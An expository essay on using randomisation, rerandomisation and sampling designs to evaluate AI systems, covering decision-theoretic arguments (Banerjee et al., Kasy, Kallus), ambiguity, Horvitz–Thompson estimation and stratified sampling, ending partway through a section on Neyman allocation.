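# Randomisation and Rerandomisation in the Evaluation of AI Systems

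## What an evaluator allocates, and what is unknown

Randomisation means using chance to decide which cases go into a test, or which people in a trial receive a treatment. In rerandomisation, the experimenter makes several random draws and keeps one that meets a rule of balance, such as the treated and untreated groups having about the same average age. Farm trials, medical trials and opinion surveys have relied on chance in these ways for most of a century. Evaluating AI systems raises the same questions, because an evaluator can nearly always examine only a small part of what a system will do. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice cannot read every answer it will give, so somebody has to choose which answers to read.

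### Three things to allocate

The simplest example is the choice of test cases. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that a company has 10,000 prompts (the requests that users type to a language model) and can pay experts to grade the model's answers to 200 of them as acceptable or failed. 8,000 of the prompts are routine, such as a request to shorten an email, and the model fails on 2% of them. The other 2,000 are sensitive, such as a question about drug doses, and the model fails on 20% of them. The model therefore fails on 160 routine prompts and 400 sensitive ones, an overall failure rate of 5.6%. The evaluator can see which prompts are routine and which are sensitive, but she does not know any of the failure rates and must estimate them from the 200 graded answers.

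Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. The scarce resource is skilled time. A red team might have 120 hours before a release to try three routes of attack: the chat window, the documents the model reads on a user's behalf, and the software tools it operates. An hour spent on the documents reveals little about the tools. A real attacker may also pick whichever route the team neglected, a worry that the grader of prompts mostly doesn't have.

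The last case is a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. If sixty junior programmers take part and thirty of them get a coding assistant, the researchers must decide which thirty. If the volunteers chose for themselves, the keenest might all take the assistant, and keenness alone could then explain a difference in scores. Companies face the same problem when they send some live requests to a new version of a model and the rest to the old one. A programmer can attempt a task for the first time only once, either with the assistant or without it. *Balancing covariates in randomized experiments with the Gram–Schmidt Walk design* (Harshaw, Sävje and colleagues, 2021) follows the usual practice of giving each participant two potential outcomes, one for each condition, of which the experiment reveals only one. The researchers want to know the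 average treatment effect, which is the mean difference between the two outcomes over all participants.

### The terms of a test

The 10,000 prompts are the pool, which has size N. The 200 that the evaluator grades are the sample, which has size n. In a trial, n is the number of people or requests that the researchers assign to a treatment. A design is the rule, fixed or random, that determines which cases enter the sample or which units get which treatment. "Grade the 200 oldest prompts" is a deterministic design because it selects the same prompts every time. "Draw 200 prompts, with every set of 200 equally likely" is a randomised design.

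Much of the disagreement over randomising concerns the difference between a design and the particular allocation it produces. *Randomization does not help much, comparability does* (2013), a critique of the practice, grants that a random mechanism is independent of every other variable, but points out that a single allocation can still be badly unbalanced. For example, a fair draw may put most of the experienced programmers in one group.

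An estimate is the number that the evaluator computes from the sample as her guess at the number she wants. If 14 of the 200 answers fail, her estimate of the failure rate is 7%. Its quality depends on how it would behave over all the selections the design could have produced. Bias is the average error over those selections. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimate from its own average, and the standard error is the square root of the variance, which brings it back to the units of the estimate. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, and it combines the two sources of trouble:

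mean squared error = bias² + variance

An example with invented numbers shows why evaluators look at the sum of squared bias and variance. A design whose estimate is always 3 percentage points too low has no variance, but its mean squared error is 9. An unbiased design with a standard error of 2 points has a mean squared error of 4. A design with a bias of 1 point and a standard error of 1 point has a mean squared error of 2, the lowest of the three, so a little bias can be worth accepting if it reduces variance. The first design's error is also the same every time, and the evaluator cannot detect it from the grades alone.

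A covariate is a feature that the evaluator knows before the test, such as a prompt's topic or a participant's years of experience. Cases that share a covariate value form a stratum, such as the routine prompts or the sensitive prompts. Balance is the similarity of covariates between two groups, or between a sample and its pool. If 20% of the prompts in a pool are sensitive, a sample with 40 sensitive prompts out of 200 matches the pool exactly on this covariate. An evaluator can achieve closer balance deliberately than by chance, but only on features that somebody recorded. Two groups of programmers matched on experience may still differ considerably in motivation, and Harshaw and colleagues describe randomisation as protection against such hidden imbalances.

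### Risk and ambiguity

Now suppose the pool is a log of last year's prompts, and the evaluator draws 200 of them at random. She cannot know in advance how many will be sensitive, but she can calculate the probabilities. A draw will contain 40 sensitive prompts on average, and about 95% of draws will contain between 29 and 51. This is risk, where the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known.

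The company, however, wants to know how the model will perform for next year's users. A hospital chain may buy licences, or the product may launch in a country where people ask about different things. The log doesn't show how often such events happen. If half of all prompts were sensitive and the model kept failing at the same two rates, the overall failure rate would be 11%, almost twice last year's rate. The evaluator and her colleagues may have different hunches about how likely such a year is, but no record exists that would show who is right. This kind of uncertainty, in which the probabilities themselves are unknown, is called ambiguity.

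In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. Daniel Ellsberg later illustrated it with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour wins the prize. No single probability can explain that preference, because anyone who thinks red is less likely than a half in the unknown urn should think black is more likely than a half, and so should be glad to bet on black there. Economists call the preference for the known urn ambiguity aversion. People who show it for both colours behave as if they considered several probabilities at once and guarded against the unfavourable ones.

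Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, distinguishes covariate shift from concept drift, two ways in which results from last year's log may not carry over to next year's users. Under covariate shift, the mix of items changes but the model's behaviour on any given item stays the same. The chapter's example is a mathematics benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with too much easy algebra, which overstates how well the model will do on a harder mix. An evaluator who knows the new mix can correct for this by reweighting the items. Under concept drift, the relation between items and results changes, as when the developer retrains the model or alters the instructions that come before each prompt. Reweighting old results can't correct for this, so the evaluator needs either fresh data or an explicit model of the change. Even under covariate shift, she can't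 reweight until she knows the new mix, which she doesn't yet know when she decides which 200 prompts to grade.

### Averages, worst cases and regret

A prior is a probability distribution over how the world might be, held before the test. An evaluator with one prior can rank designs by expected performance, which is a design's average performance under that prior. If she takes several priors seriously, she can state the set and rank designs by robust guarantee, which is a design's performance under the least favourable prior in the set, and this may give a different ranking.

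Suppose an evaluator must divide 200 gradings among different uses of a model. She thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's users will resemble last year's and a 20% chance that they will differ markedly. The middle columns of the table give invented figures for the chance, in per cent, that her test leads to the right decision about release.

| Where the gradings go | Users stay the same | Users change | Average (80/20) | Worst case | Largest regret |
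|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on last year's commonest uses | 95 | 50 | 86.0 | 50 | 28 |
| Mostly on common uses, some on rare ones | 88 | 70 | 84.4 | 70 | 8 |
| Evenly over all uses | 80 | 78 | 79.6 | 78 | 15 |

Concentrating on the most common uses gives the best average but also the worst worst case, because the test is no better than a coin toss if the users change. An even spread has the best worst case and the lowest average. These averages assume an 80% chance that users will stay the same, and ambiguity puts that figure in doubt. If the chance is below about 74%, the mixed allocation has a better average than the concentrated one. An evaluator who can say only that the chance is between 60% and 90% therefore can't tell which allocation has the best average.

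Regret is the difference between the evaluator's score and the best score she could have achieved with full knowledge. If she had known that the users would change, she would have spread her gradings evenly and scored 78. If she concentrates them instead, she scores 50, so her regret is 28. With the mixed allocation, her regret is at most 8. A different row is best on each of the three measures, so the evaluator has to decide which measure she cares about before she can use the numbers to choose an allocation.

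In *A Theory of Experimenters*, Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020) combine expected performance and the robust guarantee in one score, with a weight λ between 0 and 1 on expected performance and 1 − λ on the guarantee. They suggest thinking of the unfavourable priors as those of a sceptical audience, such as a drug regulator or journal referees, though they may equally represent the experimenter's own self-doubt. They also compare worst-case reasoning with regret and find a weakness in each. Worst-case reasoning fails if the set of priors includes one under which every option is certain to fail, because all designs then have the same guarantee and the criterion cannot rank them. Regret avoids this problem because it is zero when no option could have done better.

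Minimising the largest regret can produce inconsistent choices. For example, the table could include a fourth allocation, which bets everything on new users and scores 60 if the users stay the same and 95 if they change. The mixed allocation's largest regret would then rise from 8 to 25, while the even spread's would rise only from 15 to 17. An evaluator who minimises regret would switch from the mixed allocation to the even spread because of an option she does not choose. This is perhaps a reason to use regret as a check and not as the only rule.

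### Student, Fisher and Wald

The dispute over balance and chance began with barley trials. William Sealy Gosset, a brewer at Guinness who published under the name Student, often had only two, four or at best seven observations of a new barley, according to Ziliak (2011), in *W.S. Gosset and Some Neglected Concepts in Experimental Statistics*, an account that takes Gosset's side. He knew that soil fertility varies across a field in patterns, so he preferred to sow varieties A and B in strips in the order ABBA, which exposed both equally to good and bad ground. Ronald Fisher, who joined the Rothamsted agricultural station in 1919, wanted experimenters to assign varieties to plots at random. Fisher (1926), in *The arrangement of field experiments*, aimed to increase precision and to obtain a valid estimate of error. His case for randomisation rested on the second aim. If the treatments do not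 differ, random assignment makes the expected variation between groups match the expected variation within them, so the experiment itself provides the estimate of error. At that time Fisher could not point to a single experiment designed and analysed on his principles, as Speed (1990) observes in *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*. The principles spread fast, but strip layouts stayed in wide use for at least another decade, as Berry (2015), in *The resisted rise of randomisation in experimental design*, shows for Cambridge and its plant-breeding institutes. Student held out against randomisation until his death in 1937. In his last article he called it pedantic to keep a random layout that the experimenter could see beforehand was likely to mislead, and Speed thinks he was right that the gain in precision from balance outweighed any loss of theoretical validity. Abraham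 Wald's decision theory of 1950 provided a different argument for randomisation. Wald studied minimax rules, which make the largest possible loss as small as possible, and noted that they tend to be random. Harshaw and colleagues report that in 1981 C. F. J. Wu applied the idea to experiments and proved that the fully randomised design minimises the worst-case mean squared error.

Wu's theorem and Student's practice are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. *Optimal A Priori Balance in the Design of Controlled Experiments* (2013) proves a similar "no free lunch" result that, under some general conditions, no design has a lower worst-case variance than complete randomisation when the experimenter has no information on how covariates relate to outcomes. Critics of randomisation accept nearly the same condition. *Randomization does not help much, comparability does* recommends unrestricted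 randomisation only where no reliable background information exists. Student had such information, since he could see which way the ground sloped. An evaluator who can sort prompts into routine and sensitive may have it too, provided that the label predicts failure. Harshaw and colleagues warn that balancing on covariates that predict nothing can make an estimate worse. The evaluator may have very little information about next year's users.

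## When randomising beats the best fixed design

Suppose a company must decide whether to give a coding assistant to all its junior programmers or to none. It can first run a trial in which n programmers each attempt one task, some with the assistant and some without, and each either succeeds or fails. The manager running the trial may have firm views on how to split the programmers into two groups. Banerjee and colleagues ask when an experimenter like her should use the split she thinks best and when she should randomise. The answer depends on the size of the trial and on how much she cares about people who don't share her views.

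In their model, each participant has a type, which consists of covariates such as years of experience. Each type has two success probabilities, one with the treatment and one without. The payoff from a decision is the average success rate it would produce in the whole population. If the assistant would raise that rate from 50% to 60%, the payoff is 0.6 from adopting it and 0.5 from rejecting it. The experimenter chooses a design and a rule for turning results into a decision. In the standard randomised trial, she gives the treatment to a randomly chosen half of the participants and adopts it if they succeed at least as often as the rest. The model assumes that the participants represent the population exactly, and that nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment.

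### Her own prior and the audience's priors

The experimenter has one prior, and her audience holds a set of others. Written out, the λ-weighted score that she gives each design is:

score = λ × (expected payoff under her own prior) + (1 − λ) × (expected payoff under the worst prior in the audience's set)

The λ-weighted score is a version of an older rule for choosing under ambiguity. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), a person who cannot settle on one prior keeps a set of them and ranks each option by its expected utility under the prior least favourable to it. Here the experimenter builds the set by mixing her own prior with each of the audience's priors. Say she gives the assistant an 80% chance of being useful, one sceptic gives it 30% and another gives it 95%. With λ = 0.5, the chance is 55% under one mixed prior and 87.5% under the other, and she judges each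 design by whichever prior is worse for it. Statisticians call this way of building the set Peter Huber's ε-contamination model.

This matters only if the sceptics disagree among themselves. If everyone in the audience put the chance at 30%, the only mixed prior would be 55%, and the experimenter would behave like someone who believed 55%. If the audience represents her own doubts, the disagreement is within her own mind.

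### Why a single prior never calls for chance

An experimenter with λ = 1 cares only about her own prior. Under that prior, each assignment has an expected payoff, and a random design's expected payoff is the weighted average over the assignments it might produce. If three assignments have expected payoffs of 0.70, 0.68 and 0.60, picking one with equal probability gives 0.66 on average, while choosing the best gives 0.70. An average can't exceed its largest value, so randomising can at most match the best assignment, and only when every assignment it might produce is equally good.

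The first proposition of the 2020 paper also shows that if every participant's result has some value for the decision, then for almost every prior a single fixed assignment is strictly best, and it stays strictly best when λ is slightly below 1. The proof, in Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), *Online Appendix for “A Theory of Experimenters”*, starts from two tied assignments. One of them must test some type under some treatment that the other does not, so a tiny change in the prior that makes this one result less informative breaks the tie. *Optimal A Priori Balance in the Design of Controlled Experiments* also shows that one assignment is always optimal for a Bayesian (someone who averages over a single prior), but using it gives up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate.

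Banerjee and colleagues take this as a sign that the single-prior model describes experimenters badly, not as a reason to stop randomising, since economists often go through costly negotiations to get their partners to accept random assignment. They also doubt that fear of cheating explains the practice, because a regulator with one prior who distrusted a drug company could prescribe the most balanced assignment and leave the company no choice.

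### What a fixed design leaves untested

The case for chance needs an assumption about the sceptics, which the 2020 paper calls limited extrapolation. Take any fixed assignment, and suppose that the trial revealed the exact success rate of every combination of type and treatment that it tested. The assumption is that at least one sceptic would still expect the decision to fall short of what full knowledge would allow. In symbols, there is a number ξ greater than zero such that for every fixed assignment some prior h in the audience's set satisfies

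E_h[best payoff with full knowledge] − E_h[best payoff knowing only the tested combinations] ≥ ξ

The prior h must also be a worst case for the experimenter, in that no other prior would give a lower payoff under full knowledge.

An example from the paper, put in terms of the coding assistant, gives ξ = 1/8. There are 400 programmers, each of a different type, and the manager gives the assistant to the 200 whose names come first in the alphabet. A sceptic believes that everybody succeeds half the time, except that programmers in the second half of the alphabet either all succeed or all fail when they use the assistant. The sceptic thinks both outcomes equally likely. The average success rate with the assistant is then either 3/4 or 1/4, against 1/2 without it. Somebody who knew which case was true would adopt the assistant in the good case and reject it in the bad one, for an expected payoff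 of (3/4 + 1/2)/2 = 5/8. In the manager's trial, nobody from the second half of the alphabet uses the assistant, so the results are the same in both cases. Whatever she decides, her expected payoff is 1/2, which is 1/8 less than with full knowledge.

Choosing a different split would not help the manager, because the audience's set contains a prior of this kind for every possible half of the programmers and for either treatment. So for any fixed split, some sceptic has doubts about exactly the people it leaves out.

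A random split deals with all these sceptics at once. About 100 of the 200 programmers in the second half of the alphabet will get the assistant, and the average for the whole treated group will be around 3/4 if they all succeed or 1/4 if they all fail. An inequality in the appendix shows that the chance of a wrong decision here is below 0.2%, so the expected loss is less than 0.0005. The same holds for a sceptic worried about any other group of 200, provided he named the group before the draw.

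### Comparing the two losses

In the second proposition, a design's loss is the difference, under the mixed priors, between its worst expected payoff and the one that full knowledge would give. This loss is at most √(1/n) for the standard randomised trial, but more than (1 − λ)ξ for every fixed design, however large the trial.

To see where √(1/n) comes from, let d be the true difference in success rates between the two treatments. Choosing the worse treatment lowers the success rate by d. In a randomised trial, the probability of this mistake is at most exp(−nd²/4), which Banerjee and colleagues derive by pairing participants and treating the assignment within each pair as a coin toss. The expected loss is therefore at most d·exp(−nd²/4). This bound is small when d is large, because a mistake is unlikely, and when d is small, because a mistake does little harm. It is largest at d = √(2/n).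 With 256 participants, that is a difference of about 9 percentage points, and the expected loss is at most 0.054.

Since √(1/n) shrinks as the trial grows and (1 − λ)ξ stays constant, randomising is certain to beat the best fixed design once n exceeds 1/((1 − λ)ξ)². The thresholds for ξ = 1/8 are as follows.

| Weight on own prior (λ) | Fixed design loses more than | Randomising is sure to win above | Same, with the exact maximum of the product |
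|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | n = 256 | n = 188 |
| 0.75 | 0.0313 | n = 1,024 | n = 753 |
| 0.9 | 0.0125 | n = 6,400 | n = 4,709 |
| 0.99 | 0.00125 | n = 640,000 | n = 470,886 |

The last column uses the slightly lower bound √(2/(e·n)), which the appendix derives before rounding it up to √(1/n). This lowers the thresholds by a quarter, which shows that they are sufficient but not necessary. Below the threshold, the proposition does not settle which design is better, and randomising may still be the better design in much smaller trials.

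Halving ξ to 1/16 quadruples the threshold, so an experimenter with λ = 0.5 would need more than 1,024 participants to be sure. Nobody can measure ξ, because it describes how differently sceptics think the untested combinations might behave. It may also be zero. If there were only 20 types of programmer, and everyone of the same type had the same chances of success, a fixed design with 400 participants could test each type ten times with the assistant and ten times without it, leaving nothing to extrapolate. The model can keep ξ constant as n grows only if the number of types grows too. The appendix also simulates a population in which success depends smoothly on five covariates. Limited extrapolation fails there, and the loss from the best-balanced fixed design disappears as the sample grows.

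So the argument depends on whether people with the same recorded characteristics respond alike. Banerjee and colleagues give unrecorded characteristics as the main reason they may not. Two equally experienced programmers can respond quite differently to an assistant if one has used a similar tool for a year and nobody asked about it.

The paper's Corollary 1 explains much of the appeal of the standard trial. The bound of √(1/n) holds under every prior, so an experimenter with a large sample does not have to work out her λ or list her sceptics' beliefs. She needs randomness only in the assignment, because she decides whether to adopt the treatment by comparing two averages. *A Design-Based Minimax Theory for Network Experiments* (2026) contains a matching result for estimation. For any procedure that adds further randomness when computing the estimate, there is a deterministic estimator with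 the same or a smaller mean squared error. The assignment itself, however, has to be truly random. Assigning people by alphabetical order or time of day is not enough, because some sceptic can always suspect that the order is related to the outcome.

A fixed design can beat randomising when the trial is small or the experimenter has only herself to convince. Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a firm that tries out new machinery on its best teams, so that operating errors don't obscure the result. Early drug trials that test for toxicity use healthy volunteers and no random assignment, because any illness that follows is then easy to attribute to the drug. Online advertisers may also have only themselves to convince, but they have so many observations that they lose almost nothing by randomising to protect against their own doubts.

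The standard trial is close to optimal in this model, but another randomised procedure has a lower worst-case error. *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments* (Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) considers an experimenter who can use any design and any estimator to estimate the average effect on a yes-or-no outcome. The lowest worst-case mean squared error she can achieve is approximately 1/n − 1.62/n^(4/3). To achieve it, she tosses a separate coin for each participant and then shrinks the estimate towards zero by an amount that depends on the data. With 100 participants, the standard trial with a simple difference in averages has a worst-case mean squared error about 40% above this minimum, which makes the typical error about 18% larger. Neither procedure is better in every situation, and an evaluator may reasonably prefer the standard trial because its estimate is unbiased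 and her readers can check it by hand.

### Regret instead of limited extrapolation

The assumption of limited extrapolation partly serves to exclude the sceptic who is certain that everything will fail. Such a sceptic causes no problem under regret, where the payoff is the difference in success rates between the option the experimenter chose and the one she rejected, with negative differences given extra weight. Banerjee and colleagues can therefore drop the assumption and let the audience's set include every possible prior.

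The proof is constructive. Take any fixed split, and suppose that the programmers with the assistant succeed 50% of the time, as do those without it. Two very different situations could lie behind these results (the figures are an illustration of the general formula):

| | With the assistant | Without the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant harmful: those who got it | 50% (observed) | 90% |
| Assistant harmful: those who did not | 10% | 50% (observed) |
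| Assistant helpful: those who got it | 50% (observed) | 10% |
| Assistant helpful: those who did not | 90% | 50% (observed) |

In one situation the manager gave a harmful tool to her ablest programmers, and in the other she gave a useful tool to her weakest. The tool lowers the success rate by 40 points in the first situation and raises it by 40 in the second, and she cannot find out which situation she is in by adding participants. If a sceptic thinks the two equally likely, any decision has an even chance of being a mistake. Because mistakes count extra, the expected payoff stays below zero by an amount that does not shrink with n. A random split would give the assistant to about half of the ablest programmers and about half of the weakest. The success rates would then be near 30% with the assistant and 70% without it if the tool is harmful, and the reverse if it is useful. By the sixth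 proposition, randomising is strictly better for any λ strictly between 0 and 1 once the trial is large enough, though an experimenter with λ = 1 still does not need to randomise.

The same payoffs also explain the habit of significance testing. If the experimenter regrets wrongly adopting a treatment more than wrongly rejecting one, her best rule is to adopt it only when the measured advantage is large relative to its standard error, which is roughly what a significance test requires.

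### Kasy's case against the coin

Kasy (2016), in *Why Experimenters Might Not Always Want to Randomize*, starts from the same decision theory but recommends the opposite. His example has four units, with a covariate x equal to 0, 1, 2 and 3. The experimenter estimates the average treatment effect by the difference in average outcomes between the groups. Kasy calculates the mean squared error of several designs under two assumptions about how x affects the outcome. In both, the treatment adds 1 to the outcome and random noise has variance 1.

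| Which assignments the lottery includes | Outcome rises with x | Outcome falls with x² |
|---|---|---|
| All except "treat everyone" and "treat no one" | 3.2 | 20.6 |
| Two treated, two untreated | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| One treated from the lower pair, one from the upper pair | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Either the middle two or the outer two treated | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Each row removes some bad assignments from the set used in the row above, and the error falls each time. The last row leaves two equally good assignments, so tossing a coin between them neither raises nor lowers the error. Kasy compares randomising to adding noise with an average of zero to an estimate, which creates no bias but never makes the estimate more accurate. With a continuous covariate, no two units are alike, and one assignment is generally better than all others except the one that swaps the labels of its two groups.

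He also answers several objections. An analyst can still separate the treatment's effect from the covariates' influence, because a fixed assignment based only on recorded covariates cannot depend on anything else about the participants. The experimenter needs a prior to choose the assignment, but readers can analyse the data without it. He concedes the objection that tests require a random assignment if they get their p-values from the assignment probabilities. For people who want such tests, he suggests drawing at random among assignments with a low expected error.

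So far this is a numerical version of the single-prior argument, which Banerjee and colleagues accept. But Kasy also claims in his first proposition that randomising does not help under the minimax criterion, which seems to contradict both the 2020 paper and Wu's theorem.

### Before or after the draw

The contradiction disappears because the two analyses set the worst case at different times. Decision theorists treat the problem as a game against an opponent, nature, who chooses the state of the world to hurt the experimenter. Kasy calculates minimax risk by finding the worst state for each assignment that the lottery might produce and then averaging these worst cases, so nature in effect chooses after seeing the draw. Banerjee and colleagues explain in a footnote that they differ from him on this point, because their nature has to choose before the draw, knowing only the probabilities.

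In a variation on Kasy's four-unit example, two of the units would score 4 points higher than the others with or without the treatment, and nobody knows which two. If the experimenter always treats the same pair, the worst case is that this pair contains both high scorers. The bias is then 4 points and the variance is 1, so the mean squared error is 4² + 1 = 17. A fixed split of one against three has a worst case of 8.4. If she instead draws one of the six possible pairs at random, two of the six splits put both high scorers on the same side, and the other four have no bias. The mean squared error is therefore (2 × 17 + 4 × 1)/6, or about 6.3, whichever two units are the high scorers. But if the worst case is chosen after the draw, the treated pair can contain both high scorers every time. The average of the worst cases is then 17, the same as when she always treats the same pair.

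In *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design*, Kallus (2020) explains that randomising is optimal when the researcher announces her lottery, but not which assignment it will produce, and nature then chooses the outcomes that are worst on average over the lottery. If nature had to announce its probabilities first, the researcher could work out the best reply and would not need to randomise. This is the Bayesian case, in which those probabilities are the prior. Kallus finds it unappealing for a controlled experiment, where random assignment can give a valid answer without a prior. He also shows that when the researcher knows nothing about which of the n units will score high, the part of the worst-case variance that depends on the design is n − 1 times larger for one fixed split than for complete randomisation, even if she tosses a coin to decide which side gets the treatment.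 In the example with four units, the squared bias is 16 for the fixed pair and 5.3 on average for the random one, a ratio of exactly 3. If she knows something about the outcomes, other designs do better than complete randomisation, but in most cases they still involve chance.

To judge how often a trial will mislead, it seems right to assume that nature moves before the draw. Programmers bring their talents to the trial before anyone draws lots, and the draw doesn't change those talents. Assuming that nature moves after the draw describes a critic who looks for faults in the finished allocation and often finds one. Banerjee and colleagues accept that random assignment, though it helps people with different priors agree on a procedure beforehand, does not guarantee that they will be happy with the particular groups. An evaluator should therefore get her sceptics' agreement before she draws.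 Kasy still has a good point about recorded covariates, because the experimenter can see a badly unbalanced draw before the trial starts. The 2020 paper responds by allowing a limited number of redraws.

The timing problem also arises for a single person with nobody to persuade. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested a variant of Ellsberg's urns. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mixture. A bet on white has a 49% chance of winning. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that one can do better by tossing a fair coin and betting on green for heads and yellow for tails, which has a 50% chance of winning whatever the mixture. But after the coin lands heads, the person holds a plain bet on green, with the ambiguity she wanted to avoid, and she may be tempted to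 toss again or go back to white.

When the experimenters offered the coin bet as an option and carried it out themselves, 37% of participants still bet on white, as did 23% of those who had first watched two short videos explaining the consequences. When participants could only imagine a coin, 45% bet on white, as did 58% of those who had watched the videos. The gap between 23% and 58% is too large to be plausibly due to chance, although Kuzmics and colleagues had not planned that comparison. They interpret the results to mean that many people want to hedge but cannot hold themselves to a coin they toss in private. An evaluator who redraws until a sample feels right has the same problem, and having somebody else carry out and record the draw would solve it.

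In AI evaluation, the state of the world can change in response to the draw. This happens if a developer learns which prompts are in the test and adjusts the model to do well on them. The guarantee for a random selection then fails for the reason given by Kasy's formula. This suggests keeping the selection secret until the developer can no longer change the model.

### When two systems can answer the same case

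The results of the 2020 paper carry over most directly to trials with people or live requests, where half of the potential outcomes stay hidden, as its theoretical model assumes. In many comparisons of AI systems, however, an evaluator can give the same prompt to both the old model and the new one and grade both answers. Banerjee and colleagues do not prove a result for this case, but one can be inferred from their assumptions. If both models answer every prompt in the sample, a sceptic can no longer suppose that the new model fails on exactly the prompts it did not receive. Within the sample, ξ is zero and the evaluator does not need to assign prompts to one model or the other.

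Giving both models the same prompts can also make the comparison more precise. Suppose each model gives an acceptable answer to 90% of prompts and the evaluator can pay for 200 gradings. If she draws 200 prompts at random and sends 100 to each model, the standard error of the difference between them is about 4.2 percentage points. If she sends the same 100 prompts to both, the standard error depends on how often exactly one model fails. If this happens on 10% of prompts, the standard error is about 3.2 points. If the models failed independently, it would happen on 18% of prompts, and the standard error would again be about 4.2 points. Models often fail on the same prompts, so using the same prompts for both will usually give a more precise comparison for the same money.

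The choice of prompts then matters more than the assignment. The 2020 paper assumes a representative sample, but an evaluator who tests 200 prompts out of 10,000 cannot assume that. If she always uses the 200 oldest prompts, a sceptic can suppose that the new model does much better or much worse on the other 9,800, as the sceptic in the example did about the second half of the alphabet. Drawing the prompts at random from the pool answers him, just as the random split did in that example. Banerjee and colleagues support this analogy when they say that their results extend to participants sampled at random from a larger set of types. The random draw protects her against surprises within the pool, but not against a change in what users ask next year.

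## Random samples and fixed subsets of test cases

Running a large model on every question of a large benchmark takes a lot of computing time. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, mention a 176-billion-parameter model that needed 4,200 GPU hours for HELM, a collection of language-model tests. An evaluator who can run only some of the questions may draw them at random or use a fixed subset chosen because it predicted earlier models' scores well. The fixed subset can be more accurate, provided that the new model resembles the earlier ones, whereas the random sample comes with a guarantee that requires no assumption about where the model fails.

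### Inclusion probabilities and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate

In a simple random sample, every set of n cases from a pool of N is equally likely to be drawn, so each case has the same inclusion probability, n/N. With 200 gradings and a pool of 10,000 prompts, this probability is 2%, and each graded prompt represents 50 prompts in the pool. If 14 of the 200 answers fail, the evaluator estimates that the model would fail on 14 × 50 = 700 prompts, or 7% of the pool, which is the same as the failure rate in the sample.

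The plain average misleads her if some prompts are more likely to be selected than others. Suppose she draws 117 of the 8,000 routine prompts and 83 of the 2,000 sensitive ones. At the failure rates of the running example (2% and 20%), she can expect about 2.3 routine failures and 16.6 sensitive ones. That is 9.5% of her sample, although the model fails on only 5.6% of the pool. To correct this, she divides each result by the prompt's inclusion probability. A routine prompt had a 117/8,000 chance of selection and counts for 68.4 prompts, while a sensitive one had an 83/2,000 chance and counts for 24.1. The expected estimate is then 160 + 400 = 560 failures in 10,000 prompts, the true number for the pool.

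Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general rule in 1952. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model fails on case i and 0 if it does not, let πᵢ be the inclusion probability of case i, and let Zᵢ be 1 if the draw selects case i and 0 otherwise. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the failure rate is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ Zᵢyᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum runs over the whole pool, and unselected cases contribute zero. The proof that it is unbiased takes one step. Only the Zᵢ are random, and the average value of Zᵢ over all possible draws is πᵢ. The average of Zᵢyᵢ/πᵢ is therefore πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ, and the average of the whole estimate is (1/N) × Σ yᵢ, the true failure rate.

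The proof assumes nothing about which cases the model fails on or whether failures cluster, but it requires every πᵢ to be greater than zero. A fixed subset gives 200 prompts an inclusion probability of 1 and the other 9,800 a probability of 0, so no weighting of the 200 results can be unbiased for every possible pattern of failures.

An unbiased estimate can still be a bad one. The statistician Debabrata Basu illustrated this in 1971 with a story about a circus owner who wants the total weight of his 50 elephants but can weigh only one. The owner would like to weigh Sambo, an elephant of average size, and multiply by 50. His statistician insists on random selection, so they agree on a lottery that picks Sambo with probability 99/100 and each other elephant with probability 1/4,900. If Sambo is picked, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the herd's total weight is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If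 the largest elephant is picked, the estimate is 4,900 times that elephant's weight. The estimates average to the true total over all possible draws, but each is absurd because the inclusion probabilities are unrelated to the elephants' weights. An evaluator who gives some prompts a tiny chance of selection runs a similar risk, because one failure among them would count for thousands of prompts.

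### The worst case for each design

Suppose the evaluator always grades the same 200 prompts and knows nothing about the others. If the model passes all 200 and fails the other 9,800, she reports a failure rate of 0 when the true rate is 0.98. The average of a fixed subset of n prompts can differ from the average of the full pool of N by as much as 1 − n/N. To guarantee an error of at most 0.035 with a fixed subset, she would have to grade 9,650 prompts.

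For a simple random sample the mean squared error equals the variance, because there is no bias. If p is the failure rate in the pool,

variance = p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)

The second factor is the finite-pool correction, which reduces the variance to zero when the evaluator grades every case in the pool. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. The variance is therefore at most 0.25/200 × 9,800/9,999 = 0.001225, and the root mean squared error is at most about 0.035, no matter where the failures lie in the pool.

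This is an average over draws, and a particular draw can do worse. If the model fails on half of the prompts, about 0.5% of draws will miss the true rate by 10 percentage points or more. The thoroughly misleading set of 200 is also a possible draw, but the evaluator has practically no chance of getting it.

Evaluators usually know something about their prompts, although the figure of 0.98 was calculated as if they knew nothing. They can use this knowledge in a random design and still get unbiased estimates.

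### Strata and Neyman allocation

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the pool into strata and draws a separate random sample from each. She then multiplies each stratum's failure rate by the stratum's share of the pool and adds up the results, which gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for this design. If stratum h makes up a share Wₕ of the pool, has a standard deviation σₕ and receives nₕ gradings, the variance is approximately

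variance = Σ Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ

For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard deviation follows from the failure rate. It is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14 for routine prompts and √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.40 for sensitive ones.

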